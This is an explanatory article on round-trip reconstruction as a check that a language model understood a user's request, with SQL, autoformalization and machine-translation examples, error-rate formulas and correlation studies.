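# Round-trip reconstruction as a check that a model understood the user's intent

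## What a round-trip check is and what it compares

A round-trip check tests whether a language model understood what its user wanted. After the model turns the user's words into a translation, database query, program or logical formula, the check turns that output back into a request and compares it with what the user wrote. A difference in meaning suggests a mistake in either conversion. One advantage is that the check doesn't require a known correct answer. Also, users often can't read the query or Korean text they asked for, but they can read the reconstructed request and see whether it differs from their own.

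The *request* is the user's written statement of what they want. The *intent* is everything the user wants, including what the request leaves unsaid. The *output* is what the model produces from the request, and it is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the request.

Outside translation, most research on round-trip checks comes from three fields. Semantic parsing turns a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning that a computer can execute. The most common case is turning a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Program synthesis produces a working program from a description of what it should do. Formalization translates ordinary language into a logical or mathematical language that a computer can check. Researchers call this autoformalization when a model does the translating.

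### One request, there and back

Suppose that in September a shop manager types: "Show me the customers who have not ordered since March." The manager hopes to win back people whose last purchase was in March or earlier. The model writes this query:

```
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (
  SELECT customer_id FROM orders
  WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31');
```

The inner part of the query collects everyone with an order dated in March, and the outer part keeps everyone else. The query runs without an error and returns a plausible but wrong list of names. It wrongly omits Ben, whose last order was on 10 March, and wrongly includes Carla, who ordered nothing in March but came back in July. Ana, whose last order was in January, is correctly included, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

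Now the model receives only the query, not the manager's question, and has to put the query into plain English. It writes, "List the customers who placed no order in March." Comparing this with the manager's question shows that "since" was changed to "in."

The *forward step*, which is the step under test, turns the request into an output. The *backward step* generates a new request, the *reconstruction*, from the output alone, because anyone who could see the original request while writing the reconstruction could copy it. The backward step is usually called *back-translation* when the output is in another human language or a formal one.

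A *missed error* is a misunderstanding that the check lets through, and a *false alarm* is a correct output that it rejects. A *shared error* is a mistake in both the forward and backward steps that cancels out, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. The wording of a request can also leave part of the intent unclear. For example, the manager's sentence doesn't specify whether the list should include people who opened an account but never bought anything. The query above includes them, and whether that is correct depends on what the manager intended.

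*GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case of the same kind. The task was to find the charter number of the school whose average writing score was 499. The database already had a column of average scores, but the model's query averaged those averages over groups of schools and then looked for 499. This was valid SQL for a different question. In GBV-SQL, a language model explains each query in words, compares the explanation with the question, and rewrites the query if they don't match.

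The backward step, turning the query back into text, is harder than it looks. In *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009) wanted the text to capture the query accurately and be unambiguous and quick to understand. Their example query joins the employee table to itself through the department table and compares two salaries. A clause-by-clause description would help few users, but a user can check "Find the names of employees who make more than their managers" at a glance.

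Ambiguity causes a different problem. McKeown's *Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information* explained it in 1983 with the question "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?", in which either the books or the computers could date from the '60s. A reconstruction that repeated the question would match it perfectly without showing which reading the system had chosen. McKeown's program therefore broke the question up and rearranged it, so that the paraphrase contained either "those computers date from the '60s" or "those books date from the '60s". A useful reconstruction has to differ from the request in wording, which is a problem for any comparison method that rewards identical wording.

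### Two places to compare

*Request-side comparison* sets the reconstruction against the original request, as in the example so far. *Output-side comparison* runs the reconstruction forward again and sets the second output against the first. For the manager's question the two loops look like this:

```
REQUEST-SIDE

request          "customers who have not ordered since March"
   | forward
query            customers with no order dated in March
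   | backward
reconstruction   "customers who placed no order in March"

compare request with reconstruction:       different


OUTPUT-SIDE

request          "customers who have not ordered since March"
   | forward
first query      customers with no order dated in March
   | backward
reconstruction   "customers who placed no order in March"
   | forward
second query     customers with no order dated in March

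compare first query with second query:     same
```

One loop catches the mistake and the other misses it. The misreading happened only in the first forward step, and every later step preserved it accurately, so the two queries match even though both are wrong.

Researchers still use output-side comparison because queries, programs and formulas can be compared much more precisely than English sentences can. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett run the longer loop on Texas statutes. They translate a legal rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula, then use a logic program to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They state that agreement does not guarantee correctness, and they add a separate request-side comparison of the English texts.

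Some round trips involve no user request. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) starts from existing code. A model describes the code in a sentence, then writes new code from that sentence, and the round trip succeeds if the new code behaves like the old. The paper calls the description step "forward" because its loop begins there, but that step corresponds to the backward step as defined above. The score measures a model's combined skill at describing and writing code, not whether it understood a particular user's words.

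### Ways of comparing

The oldest automatic method counts shared words. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind in machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of words and short runs of words that two texts share. It depends on wording and hardly at all on meaning. For example, "customers who have ordered since March" reuses six of the seven words in "customers who have not ordered since March" but means the opposite. "Clients whose last purchase was in March or earlier" is a fair paraphrase of the second phrase but shares only one word with it. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives an example from a free online translator. A sentence about Russian courts acquitting a man was translated into German and came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". The pair would have a BLEU score of 0.5882, because about two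 thirds of the original words survived in some order.

Embedding similarity does not depend on exact words, so synonyms do little harm. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The score measures how close two lists are. But it responds mostly to subject matter, and both versions of the manager's question are about customers, orders and March. A changed preposition or a lost "not" may barely affect the score.

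One statement entails another if the second follows from the first. Checking entailment in both directions comes closer to testing whether two texts mean the same thing. If the request and the reconstruction entail each other, the reconstruction has not lost or added any conditions. Both directions fail for the manager's question, because Ben ordered in March but has not ordered since, while Carla did not order in March but has ordered since. If the manager had asked only about customers in Ohio, and the query's only error was to leave Ohio out, the request would entail the reconstruction but the reconstruction would not entail the request. That result would show that a condition was missing. In practice, a trained classifier estimates the probability of entailment in each direction. Amrollahi and colleagues call two texts equivalent when both probabilities are at least 0.7 and the probability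 of a contradiction is below 0.2. Their reconstructions tended to reuse the formulas' stiff vocabulary, which made them wordier than the statute, and the classifier counted the extra words as extra conditions even where the formula was faithful.

A language-model judge reads both texts and gives a verdict, usually with reasons. It can detect a difference, such as "since" versus "in", that a similarity score would obscure. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) points out that the judge's task is also fairly easy for translation, because it compares two English passages and doesn't need to know the intermediate language. But the verdict depends on the instructions as well as the texts. Amrollahi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which step of a failed loop had gone wrong. On traffic rules, it chose the first step in 85%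 of cases when told to examine the steps in order, and in 9% without that instruction.

Some judges combine the backward step and the comparison. *ROSE* (2026), a method for scoring database queries, has a model describe what a query does and decide in the same reply whether the query answers the question. This resembles a round-trip check, but the model can see the question while it writes the description, so the description is not an independent reconstruction.

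The simplest way to compare outputs is to run both versions. Allamanis and colleagues use unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers keep alongside their code, because proving two programs equivalent is hard in practice and the tests often exist already. This method can only detect differences that show up in the cases someone thought to include. If Ana were the only customer in a test database, queries for "no order since March" and "no order in March" would return the same list, but the lists would differ if the database also included Ben or Carla.

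An SMT solver can compare two formulas without relying on chosen cases. It is a program that determines whether any situation could make a set of logical formulas true together. To compare two formulas, it searches for a situation in which they disagree. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. If one exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample, which for the two March queries could be a customer like Ben. The method is sensitive to every logical difference, even one that appears only in unlikely situations. It does not check whether the symbols in the formulas mean what the user's words meant, and it needs both formulas in the same fixed vocabulary, which somebody has to build first.

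Finally, a person can read the reconstruction. If that person is the user, they can compare it with what they meant, including anything they left out of the request, which no automatic method can access. *SQLucid* (2024), an interface for database questions, shows users a plain-language explanation of the query that they can edit when it is wrong. A hired rater can compare the reconstruction only with the request. In both cases, the result depends heavily on how closely the person reads.

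### From questionnaires to code and logic

The method comes from survey research and is older than language models. A psychologist who gives the same questionnaire to people in two countries needs to know that the questions mean the same after translation, but often speaks only one of the languages. Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970) made back-translation widely known. In that study, 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, who between them spoke ten languages besides English, translated or back-translated six essays. Coulthard's thesis *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (2013), which is hostile to the practice, describes the procedure in detail. One bilingual translated the English text, and another translated the result back into English "blindly", without having read the original. Raters then compared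 the two English texts and wrote down every difference that might change the meaning, such as "food" coming back as "hunger".

That comparison was one of five criteria Brislin tried. Bilingual raters also compared the original directly with the translation, and readers of the translations and back-translations answered factual questions about them. Other volunteers followed translated instructions for assembling a picture from blue and green paper. Brislin also tested whether bilinguals answered a questionnaire similarly in both languages. Brislin warned that two matching English texts do not prove that the translation between them is good. For example, both translators may habitually pair "amigo" with "friend" although the words are not equivalent.

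Back-translation predates Brislin. Coulthard describes a 1963 survey in Laos that went through Thai in both directions because no one was available to translate from English into Lao. When the English came back changed, the researcher checked the translations and also revised the original English. Brislin did the same with his questionnaire, which took three rounds and more than 200 hours of work. A mismatch can therefore help improve the request as well as the output.

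Free translation on the web brought the technique to the general public. After the search engine AltaVista teamed up with the translation company Systran in 1997, millions of people could produce text in languages they did not know, and the obvious way to test it was to translate a sentence into the other language and back. Van Zaanen and Zwarts, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, describe the round trip as something lay people often do and people in the field know intuitively to be a poor evaluation method.

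Database researchers had come to the idea through question answering. McKeown's paraphraser was part of a system called CO-OP, which showed users how it had interpreted their question before starting a possibly lengthy search, so that they could rephrase. For code, Allamanis and colleagues drew on property-based testing, in which programmers state a rule that must hold for every input. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it must give back the original. Amrollahi and colleagues apply the round trip to logic in their work on statutes.

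### Back-translation as a source of training data

In machine learning, "back-translation" more often means a way of making training data than a round-trip check. Skorobogat and colleagues trace the training-data use to a 2016 paper by Sennrich and colleagues. A developer who wants to train an English-to-German system but has few translated texts can take untranslated German texts, have a machine translate them into English, and train on the resulting pairs. The method doesn't require a comparison with an original request, because there isn't one.

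The same practice exists for databases. In *Skeletons Matter* (2025), a model receives an SQL query and writes a natural-sounding question that the query would answer. Given a second prompt, a model then revises the query if it does not fit the question. The resulting question-query pairs are for training.

One project can combine the two uses. For *SciTrek* (2025), a set of test and training questions about scientific articles, a model turned SQL queries into English questions and then turned each question back into SQL. A question stayed in the set only if the original and reconstructed queries returned identical results. With up to ten attempts per query, 82.9% of the combinations of query and article collection yielded a valid question. This is a round-trip check, but it tests the wording of a question that a model wrote to fit a query.

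## What agreement and disagreement can prove

Three equations describe the loop. The request is *x*, the forward step is *f*, and the backward step is *g*:

```
y  = f(x)     output
x' = g(y)     reconstruction
y' = f(x')    second output (output-side comparison only)
```

Request-side comparison checks *x* against *x'*, and output-side comparison checks *y* against *y'*. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so *f* and *g* are not strictly functions, but the equations hold for any single run.

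If the comparison is accurate, a difference between *x* and *x'* proves that at least one step changed the meaning, but not which one. A match proves less, because it can occur either when both steps preserve the meaning or when their errors cancel out.

### Output-side comparison never consults the request

Combining the last two equations gives *y'* = *f*(*g*(*y*)), which does not contain *x*, so the verdict depends only on the first output. Suppose one manager asks for customers who "have not ordered since March", another asks for customers who "placed no order in March", and the model writes the same query for both, returning customers with no order in March. The query is wrong for the first manager and right for the second, but every later step is the same, so output-side comparison gives the same verdict for both. A more powerful solver or a larger test database wouldn't help, because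 the comparison still wouldn't use the original request.

As in the March example, a wrong query will usually pass the check. If *g* describes *y* accurately and *f* handles *x'* correctly, *y'* matches *y* even when *y* is a misreading of *x*. More reliable later steps therefore make a misreading more likely to pass. Amrollahi and colleagues call this outcome a "semantically different fixed point". In their example, the first translation of a legal rule drops one of its conditions, and both the English back-translation and the second formula omit it too.

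Disagreement between *y* and *y'* also doesn't prove that *y* is wrong. It proves that *g* misdescribed *y* or that *f* misread *x'*, and both of those steps come after the one that produced *y*, the user's output. A faithful first formula can therefore fail the check because of a bad back-translation. When Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 diagnose its own failed loops on Texas traffic rules, it located the first fault in the original formalization 25% of the time, in the back-translation 21% of the time, and in the second formalization 55% of the time. These are a model's judgments, but if they are roughly right, the first formula was faithful in about three quarters of the diagnosed failures.

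Output-side disagreement can still help reveal a problem, because a rule that is hard to formalize the first time is also hard the second time. One recurring cause of failure in the Texas study was that the fixed vocabulary lacked a needed concept. The two formulas approximated it with different substitutes, so their disagreement indirectly revealed a problem with the first formula.

Theorems pose an additional problem that traffic rules and database queries don't. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that any two statements a prover can prove count as logically equivalent, because it can prove each separately without finding any connection between them. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give an example in *The Faithfulness Gap*. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum somewhere in the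 set. A faulty formalization states only that for every point in the set, there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since both points can be the same one. Both statements are provable, so a strong enough prover can certify them as equivalent. Li and colleagues found that under two of four prompts, a language model proved that each statement implies the other for about two in five non-equivalent pairs.

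### How request-side comparison misses errors

Comparing *x* with *x'* would catch the March mistake if the backward step described the query accurately. The comparison can still miss errors for several reasons.

The first is a shared error. Suppose the manager asks for customers who ordered in March, and the database records the time of each order as well as the date. The model writes `BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'`. Here the second date means midnight at the start of 31 March, so the query leaves out nearly all of that day's orders. A model that wrongly treats this range as covering the whole month will make the same mistake when it reads the query, and will reconstruct the request as "customers who ordered in March", which matches the original.

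*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) derives the probability that a wrong description still leads back to the original formula in a similar loop, where a model describes a formula in English and then formalizes the description. The probability is (1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)p_H, where p_I and p_A are the chances that the model describes and formalizes correctly, and p_H is the chance that it recovers the original formula by chance after a wrong description. If both steps are 90% reliable and p_H is 0.1, the result is one in a thousand.

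That calculation treats the two mistakes as independent, but when an error is shared, the first mistake leads to the second. If every wrong description involved a shared error, the probability of a false pass would be 1 − p_I, or one in ten, which is a hundred times higher. Karia and colleagues also expect repeated loops to make false passes even rarer, because each repetition multiplies the probability by another small one. But a shared error can recur every time, so repetition may not reveal it.

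The backward step can also repair a mistake instead of describing it. Given the query for customers with no order in March, a model might write "customers who have not ordered since March" because shops more often look for lapsed customers. The model may know exactly what the query does but describe a more sensible query instead. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026), a study of translations from English into logic, tries to prevent this with the instruction "Describe the formula as written; do not repair it or add knowledge."

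A reconstruction can match the request just because the output contains the original wording. Programmers often put a comment above a query, such as `-- customers who have not ordered since March`. A backward step that copies the comment will reproduce the request whatever the code does. In translation, a word that the system leaves in the original language comes back intact, which is one explanation for some early results on round-trip scores. In a formula, if the model invents a single predicate called `not_ordered_since_march`, the name is enough to reconstruct the request even though the model hasn't analyzed it. The vocabulary rules that Amrollahi and colleagues adopted make this harder, because each predicate must express one concept and names can't include numeric thresholds.

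An ambiguous request can pass through both steps without a clear mistake in either. "Since March" can mean since the beginning of March or since the end of it. The manager meant the end, so the list should include Ben, who last ordered on 10 March. A query that excludes everyone with an order on or after 1 March leaves him out. "Have not ordered since March" is still a reasonable description of that query, so the reconstruction matches the request. A more explicit reconstruction, such as "customers with no order on or after 1 March", would let the manager notice the problem.

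Researchers disagree about how to define faithfulness when a request has several readings. Mohammad and Sheikh imagine a probability distribution over the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate's score is the probability that it is equivalent to one drawn from that distribution. If 60% of readers took "since March" to mean since the end of March and 40% since the beginning, no query could score above 60%. Clark and Katz instead accept a formula that matches any admissible reading, so both queries would pass. This is more forgiving, but their checker also accepted formulas that turned "Some A is not P" into "no A is P", a reading its grammar allows but speakers rarely mean. Neither definition identifies which reading a particular user intended.

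Finally, the user may have left something out. The manager is planning a mailing and doesn't want to contact people who have unsubscribed, but never said so. The query doesn't exclude them and the reconstruction doesn't mention them, so the comparison shows no mismatch. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks code, formal specifications and plain-language descriptions against one another. It sets this problem aside by assuming that each description determines the program's result for every input, but few ordinary requests are that precise.

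### A probability model of the round trip

Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, worked out mathematically which sentences a round trip treats as equivalent. Their subject was paraphrasing, where a system translates a sentence into another language and back to get a new wording. The probability that *x* comes back as *x'* is a sum over every possible intermediate translation *y*:

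```
P(x' | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · P(x' | y)
```

Each term is the chance of translating *x* as *y*, multiplied by the chance of translating *y* back as *x'*. Bayes' rule turns the sum into a product of two factors:

```
P(x' | x) = P(x') · S(x, x')

S(x, x')  = Σ_y P(y | x) · P(y | x') / P(y)
```

P(*x'*) measures how common the sentence *x'* is in general. *S* is a similarity score that is the same in both directions. It is high when the two sentences share likely translations, and one shared translation can be enough.

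Their example is the Spanish sentence "Irá a la escuela", which can mean either "He will go to school" or "She will go to school", because Spanish often leaves out the pronoun. For illustration, suppose the two English sentences are equally common and a translator omits the pronoun 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it writes "Él irá" for "he" or "Ella irá" for "she". Then:

```
S(he, she) = (0.9 × 0.9) / 0.9                        = 0.9
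S(he, he)  = (0.9 × 0.9) / 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) / 0.05   = 1.1
```

Multiplying each score by 0.5, the frequency of each English sentence, gives a 45% chance that "He will go to school" comes back as "She will go to school". The two sentences look almost equivalent because they share one ambiguous translation. Ormazabal and colleagues show in an appendix that keeping only the most likely translation can make this worse. Here, it would discard the translations with pronouns, so the round trip would return "he" and "she" equally often.

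Likewise, if a model often writes the March query for both "since March" and "in March", the round trip treats those requests as similar, even though they mean different things. The factor P(*x'*) also gives more weight to common requests among those that could have led to a query, which helps explain why a backward step might repair a mistake.

Ormazabal and colleagues solve this by requiring the two sentences to have the same full distribution of translations, a requirement they then relax because an exact match is practically impossible. A checker could do something similar by generating many outputs from *x* and many from *x'*, then comparing the two sets. This would separate "he" from "she" once enough translations with pronouns appeared, but it would take far more computation than one round trip. It would also miss any misreading the model makes every time for both texts.

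### Why correct outputs fail

Many false alarms come from the backward step. Suppose the model gets the March query right, listing everyone with no order on or after 1 April, but then describes it as "customers who ordered before April". That description would include Carla, who returned in July, so the comparison would reject a correct query. Amrollahi and colleagues had a similar problem with exceptions in legal rules. Their back-translations sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next step then formalized the inverted meaning.

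A correct output can also omit details of the request. If the manager writes, "I'm planning a mailing, so show me the customers who have not ordered since March," the query has no place for the reason, so its absence from the reconstruction isn't an error. In the Spanish example, "Irá a la escuela" is a good translation of "He will go to school", but whether it passes depends on which pronoun the backward step produces.

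Harmless differences in form can also cause false alarms, even with careful judges. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) checked a textbook that an AI agent had translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One definition required that some constant bound all the powers of a matrix. The Lean version let the user supply that constant, which is a standard convention. A language model that compared the two versions directly, without a round trip, treated the constant as an extra condition and marked the definitions as different. Two of the researchers examined the case and judged the Lean version faithful.

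The right standard also depends on the task. A theorem that proves more than the user asked for is usually acceptable, so Meek and colleagues accept a formal statement that implies the textbook's statement even if the reverse doesn't hold. But a query for a list of customers is wrong if it returns extra people. Requiring equivalence for theorems would therefore cause false alarms, and accepting one-way implication for queries would let wrong ones through.

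### How many accepted outputs are still wrong

Three rates determine how far a user can trust an output that passes. Let *p* be the share of requests that the model misreads, *s* the share of those misreadings that the check catches, and *α* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the check rejects. The accepted outputs consist of missed misreadings, *p*(1 − *s*), and correct outputs that pass, (1 − *p*)(1 − *α*). The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore:

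```
            p(1 − s)
─────────────────────────────
 p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − α)
```

Suppose a model misreads 20% of requests, and the check catches 60% of the misreadings with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Then 10% of accepted outputs are still wrong, compared with 20% without the check. If shared errors reduce the catch rate to 30%, the figure rises to about 16%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 requests.

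| | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misread and accepted | 80 | 140 |
| Correct and accepted | 720 | 720 |
| **Share of accepted outputs that are wrong** | **10%** | **16%** |
| Misread and rejected | 120 | 60 |
| Correct and rejected | 80 | 80 |
| **Share of rejected outputs that are wrong** | **60%** | **43%** |

In the second case, most of the rejected outputs are correct. A system that automatically rewrote every rejected output would mostly be rewriting correct ones, and might break some of them.

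The formula also shows when a check is useful. The ratio of wrong to right outputs starts at *p*/(1 − *p*), and the check multiplies it by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *α*). The ratio falls only if *s* is greater than *α*, meaning that the check rejects a larger share of misreadings than of correct outputs. If the two rates are equal, the check is no better than discarding outputs at random. Tests with planted errors give very different rates. With *p* at 20%, Mohammad and Sheikh's back-translation results (*s* = 0.59, *α* = 0.03) would leave just under 10% of accepted outputs wrong, while one of Clark and Katz's output-side tests (*s* = 0.16, *α* = 0.06) would leave 18%.

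A single catch rate, *s*, hides large differences between kinds of error. If a third of a model's misreadings involve things the user never said, and the check catches none of those, *s* can't exceed about 0.67, even if the check catches all the others.

A rejection also becomes weaker evidence of a misreading as models improve. Suppose a model misreads only 2% of requests, with the original rates of *s* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.1. About 1% of its accepted outputs would be wrong, but only about 11% of its rejected outputs would be misreadings. A reviewer would find about eight false alarms for every real error, and might stop reading the rejections carefully.

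### What this means for designing a check

Hiding the original request from the backward step also means removing any comments, names or earlier messages that could reveal it. Karia and colleagues clear the model's context between steps. Sun and colleagues have a model write a description in one call and judge whether it matches the original in another, with no memory shared between the calls. They also replace the function name `maxArray` with `foo` when they rebuild a program from its formal specification, because the original name reveals what the program is for.

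These precautions prevent copying but not shared errors. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write and to judge the descriptions, and they acknowledge that any inherent model bias remains. Using a different model for the backward step should help, because it is less likely to share the first model's misconceptions about, say, how SQL handles dates. Meek and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to formalize their textbook, DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate the Lean code back into English, and gpt-oss-120b to compare the English texts. They chose a different model family for the comparison "to avoid correlated blind spots".

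Different models can still learn the same mistakes from similar training data, and a weaker model may describe correct outputs badly, which raises *α*. A rule-based program could also do the backward step without guessing what the user probably meant, but its stiff wording may cause errors in an automatic comparison.

Retrying a failed reconstruction reduces false alarms but also lets more misreadings through. Sun and colleagues generate three descriptions and accept the output if any one matches. If the three attempts were independent and each had the rates in the first example, false alarms would fall from 10% to 0.1%, but the catch rate would also fall, from 60% to about 22%, because a misreading would have to fail all three times to be caught. About 16% of accepted outputs would then be wrong, instead of 10%. Real attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, so the changes would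 probably be smaller.

Most importantly, the check should compare the request, *x*, with its reconstruction, *x'*. Comparing outputs can be a useful addition, but it can't replace this comparison. This matters even more when a system repairs its own failures. Amrollahi and colleagues' system keeps revising until its two formulas agree, and it doesn't use its comparison of the English texts to guide those revisions. If it attributes the disagreement to the second formalization, it changes only *y'*. The formulas may then agree even though *y*, the output the user receives, hasn't changed.

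## Correlation studies in machine translation

Translation has the longest record of experiments on round-trip checks because its researchers already had ways to measure quality. They could score each translation and its reconstruction, then see whether the two scores rose and fell together. A correlation coefficient summarizes the result as a number from −1 to 1. At 1 the two scores always rise together, at 0 they are unrelated, and at −1 one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient, *r*, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's, *ρ*, uses only their rank order.

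The studies below all use request-side comparison. They differ in how they measure translation quality, which system translates back, and, most importantly, whether each data point is a whole translation system or a single sentence. Similar studies exist for programs, and other trials test what users decide after reading a back-translation.

### The negative results of 2005

Somers wanted to know whether round trips could help people who used free translation websites and couldn't read the results. In the first experiment, Somers tested whether a round trip could identify the best of five sites: Babelfish, Freetranslation, Systran, ProMT and Worldlingo. Each site translated four texts of about 100 sentences, then translated its own output back. Two texts came from French tourist-office web pages and two from the proceedings of the European Parliament. This gave 20 pairs of scores. In each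 pair, one score measured how closely the translation matched a human translation, and the other measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original.

The correlation was −0.04 using BLEU and 0.61 using the F-score, another measure of matching words. Somers called the 0.61 result "nowhere near useful for our purposes". The site with the best translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip for two of the texts.

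Somers's second experiment tested whether a round trip could show how well a text suits machine translation, which a web designer might want to know before publishing a page. It compared three of the earlier texts with three easy ones: the story of Goldilocks, some Canadian weather forecasts, and phrases for tourists. The BLEU scores of the translations separated the easy texts from the hard ones, but the scores of the reconstructions were about the same for all six. The correlation between translation and reconstruction scores was −0.31 with BLEU and 0.59 with the F-score.

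These samples are small. Even if the 20 pairs were independent, a result of −0.04 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.4, and six texts are too few to establish much. Somers also acknowledged the more basic weakness that no person had rated the translations. Both scores rewarded matching words, so the experiments couldn't show whether round-trip scores track quality as a reader would judge it.

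Somers's explanation of the failure has held up better than the coefficients. When these sites couldn't analyze a sentence, they translated it word for word, and reversing a word-for-word translation recovers most of the original words. One site turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" and then back into "tit for tat", so the round trip missed the error. Round trips also produced false alarms. "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

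### From matching words to matching meaning

Fifteen years later, both the translation systems and the methods of comparison had changed. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) suspected that BLEU had caused the earlier failure. They pointed to a 2010 study by Aiken and Park, in which human ratings of reconstructions did correlate with human ratings of translations, so an automatic measure that responded to meaning might work too.

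One of their examples shows that BLEU can give a low score to a reconstruction that keeps the meaning but changes the wording. The sentence "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" was translated into German and back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". BLEU ranked this reconstruction 1,947th out of 1,997 for similarity to its original. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words and parts of words, ranked it 1,033rd.

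Moon and colleagues used data from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, where human raters had scored competing systems on a scale from 0 to 100. The data covered 15 language directions, with 11 to 22 systems in each. Google Translate translated every system's output back into the source language, whereas each of Somers's sites had translated its own output back. Moon and colleagues then correlated each system's average round-trip score with its average human rating.

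BERTScore had an average *r* of 0.79 for translation into English and 0.65 for translation out of English. Round-trip BLEU had 0.60 and 0.22. YiSi-2, the best competing method that covered every direction without a human reference translation, had 0.58 and 0.44. Ordinary BLEU, which needs a human reference translation, averaged 0.91 both ways.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely. With BERTScore, the correlation was 0.97 for English to Kazakh but only 0.07 for English to Chinese. Moon and colleagues suggest that correlations were high where the competing systems differed greatly in quality, because good and bad systems are then easy to tell apart. When they kept only the top systems, the correlations generally fell toward zero or below.

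Moon and colleagues also tried eight systems for the backward step from German to English. With the weakest, the correlation fell from about 0.95 to 0.79 for BERTScore and from about 0.80 to 0.51 for round-trip BLEU. But the most accurate backward system did not give the best results. The researchers suggest that systems trained on the conference's own data sometimes repaired a faulty translation. A forward system might shorten "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and the backward system might restore the full name. This is the repair problem described earlier, which a better-trained backward system can make worse.

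Part of the improvement probably came from recognizing paraphrases. Moon and colleagues tested the measures on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but didn't always mean the same thing. In one pair, "Southport Tower" and "Macleod Trail" were swapped. BERTScore ranked that pair 7,505th out of 8,000 for similarity, while BLEU ranked it 2,942nd. Across the two test sets, BERTScore's overall scores for spotting paraphrases were 0.72 and 0.51 out of 1, so it still made many mistakes on pairs like these. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) also compared meanings through embeddings.

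In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead attributed the early failures to statistical translation systems, which learned from counts of matching phrases and could copy words into the output untranslated. Neural systems lack this copying mechanism, and they found that round trips through these systems did predict the quality of the forward translation. Their round-trip scores also improved a separate quality-estimation model and helped identify entrants in translation competitions who were gaming the evaluation.

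Copying can't be the whole explanation. Moon and colleagues compared how round-trip BLEU performed on systems from 2012, most of them statistical, and on neural systems from 2019. For English to German, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.80, as Zhuo and colleagues' account would predict. But it fell from 0.53 to 0.13 for German to English, and from 0.26 to −0.63 for English to Czech. For German to English, BERTScore did about as well on both generations of systems. The choice of metric seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of system.

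### Why a good ranking can hide a poor check

A check can be very good at showing a developer which translation system is better on average, yet very bad at showing a user whether a particular translation is right.

The misreading rate *p*, catch rate *s* and false-alarm rate *α* from the previous section show why. Together they give the share of all sentences that the check rejects:

```
p·s + (1 − p)·α  =  α + p(s − α)
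```

If *s* and *α* are the same for every system and *s* is greater than *α*, the rejection rate rises linearly with *p*. Suppose *s* is 0.3 and *α* is 0.1, and three systems misread 10%, 20% and 30% of sentences. The check will reject 12%, 14% and 16% of their translations. Given enough sentences, the check ranks the systems correctly, and the correlation between rejection rate and error rate is 1.

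The round-trip check misses 70% of misreadings. For the best system, three quarters of the check's rejections are false alarms. For the middle system, the sentence-level correlation between misreadings and rejections is only about 0.23. Averaging over many sentences removes the errors that make the check unreliable on a single sentence.

The same formula helps explain Somers's results, where *s* probably differed between systems. A system that translates word for word makes more mistakes, but they are easier to reverse. If it misreads 40% of sentences and the check catches only a tenth of those errors, the rejection rate is 10%, lower than the 14% for a system that misreads half as many sentences.

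Moon and colleagues tested single sentences as well as whole systems, using the same translations and round-trip scores. For single sentences they used a form of Kendall's *τ*, which measures how often the translation that people preferred, out of two, also has the higher round-trip score. A value of 1 means that it always does, −1 that it never does, and 0 that it does half the time. The last column of the table converts *τ* into an approximate share of pairs in the right order. All the figures are for BERTScore.

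| Direction | Whole systems, *r* | Single sentences, *τ* | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English to Kazakh | 0.97 | 0.58 | 79% |
| English to German | 0.95 | 0.19 | 60% |
| Chinese to English | 0.91 | 0.26 | 63% |
| German to English | 0.65 | −0.09 | 46% |
| English to Chinese | 0.07 | 0.06 | 53% |
| **Average into English** | **0.79** | **0.12** | **56%** |
| **Average out of English** | **0.65** | **0.27** | **63%** |

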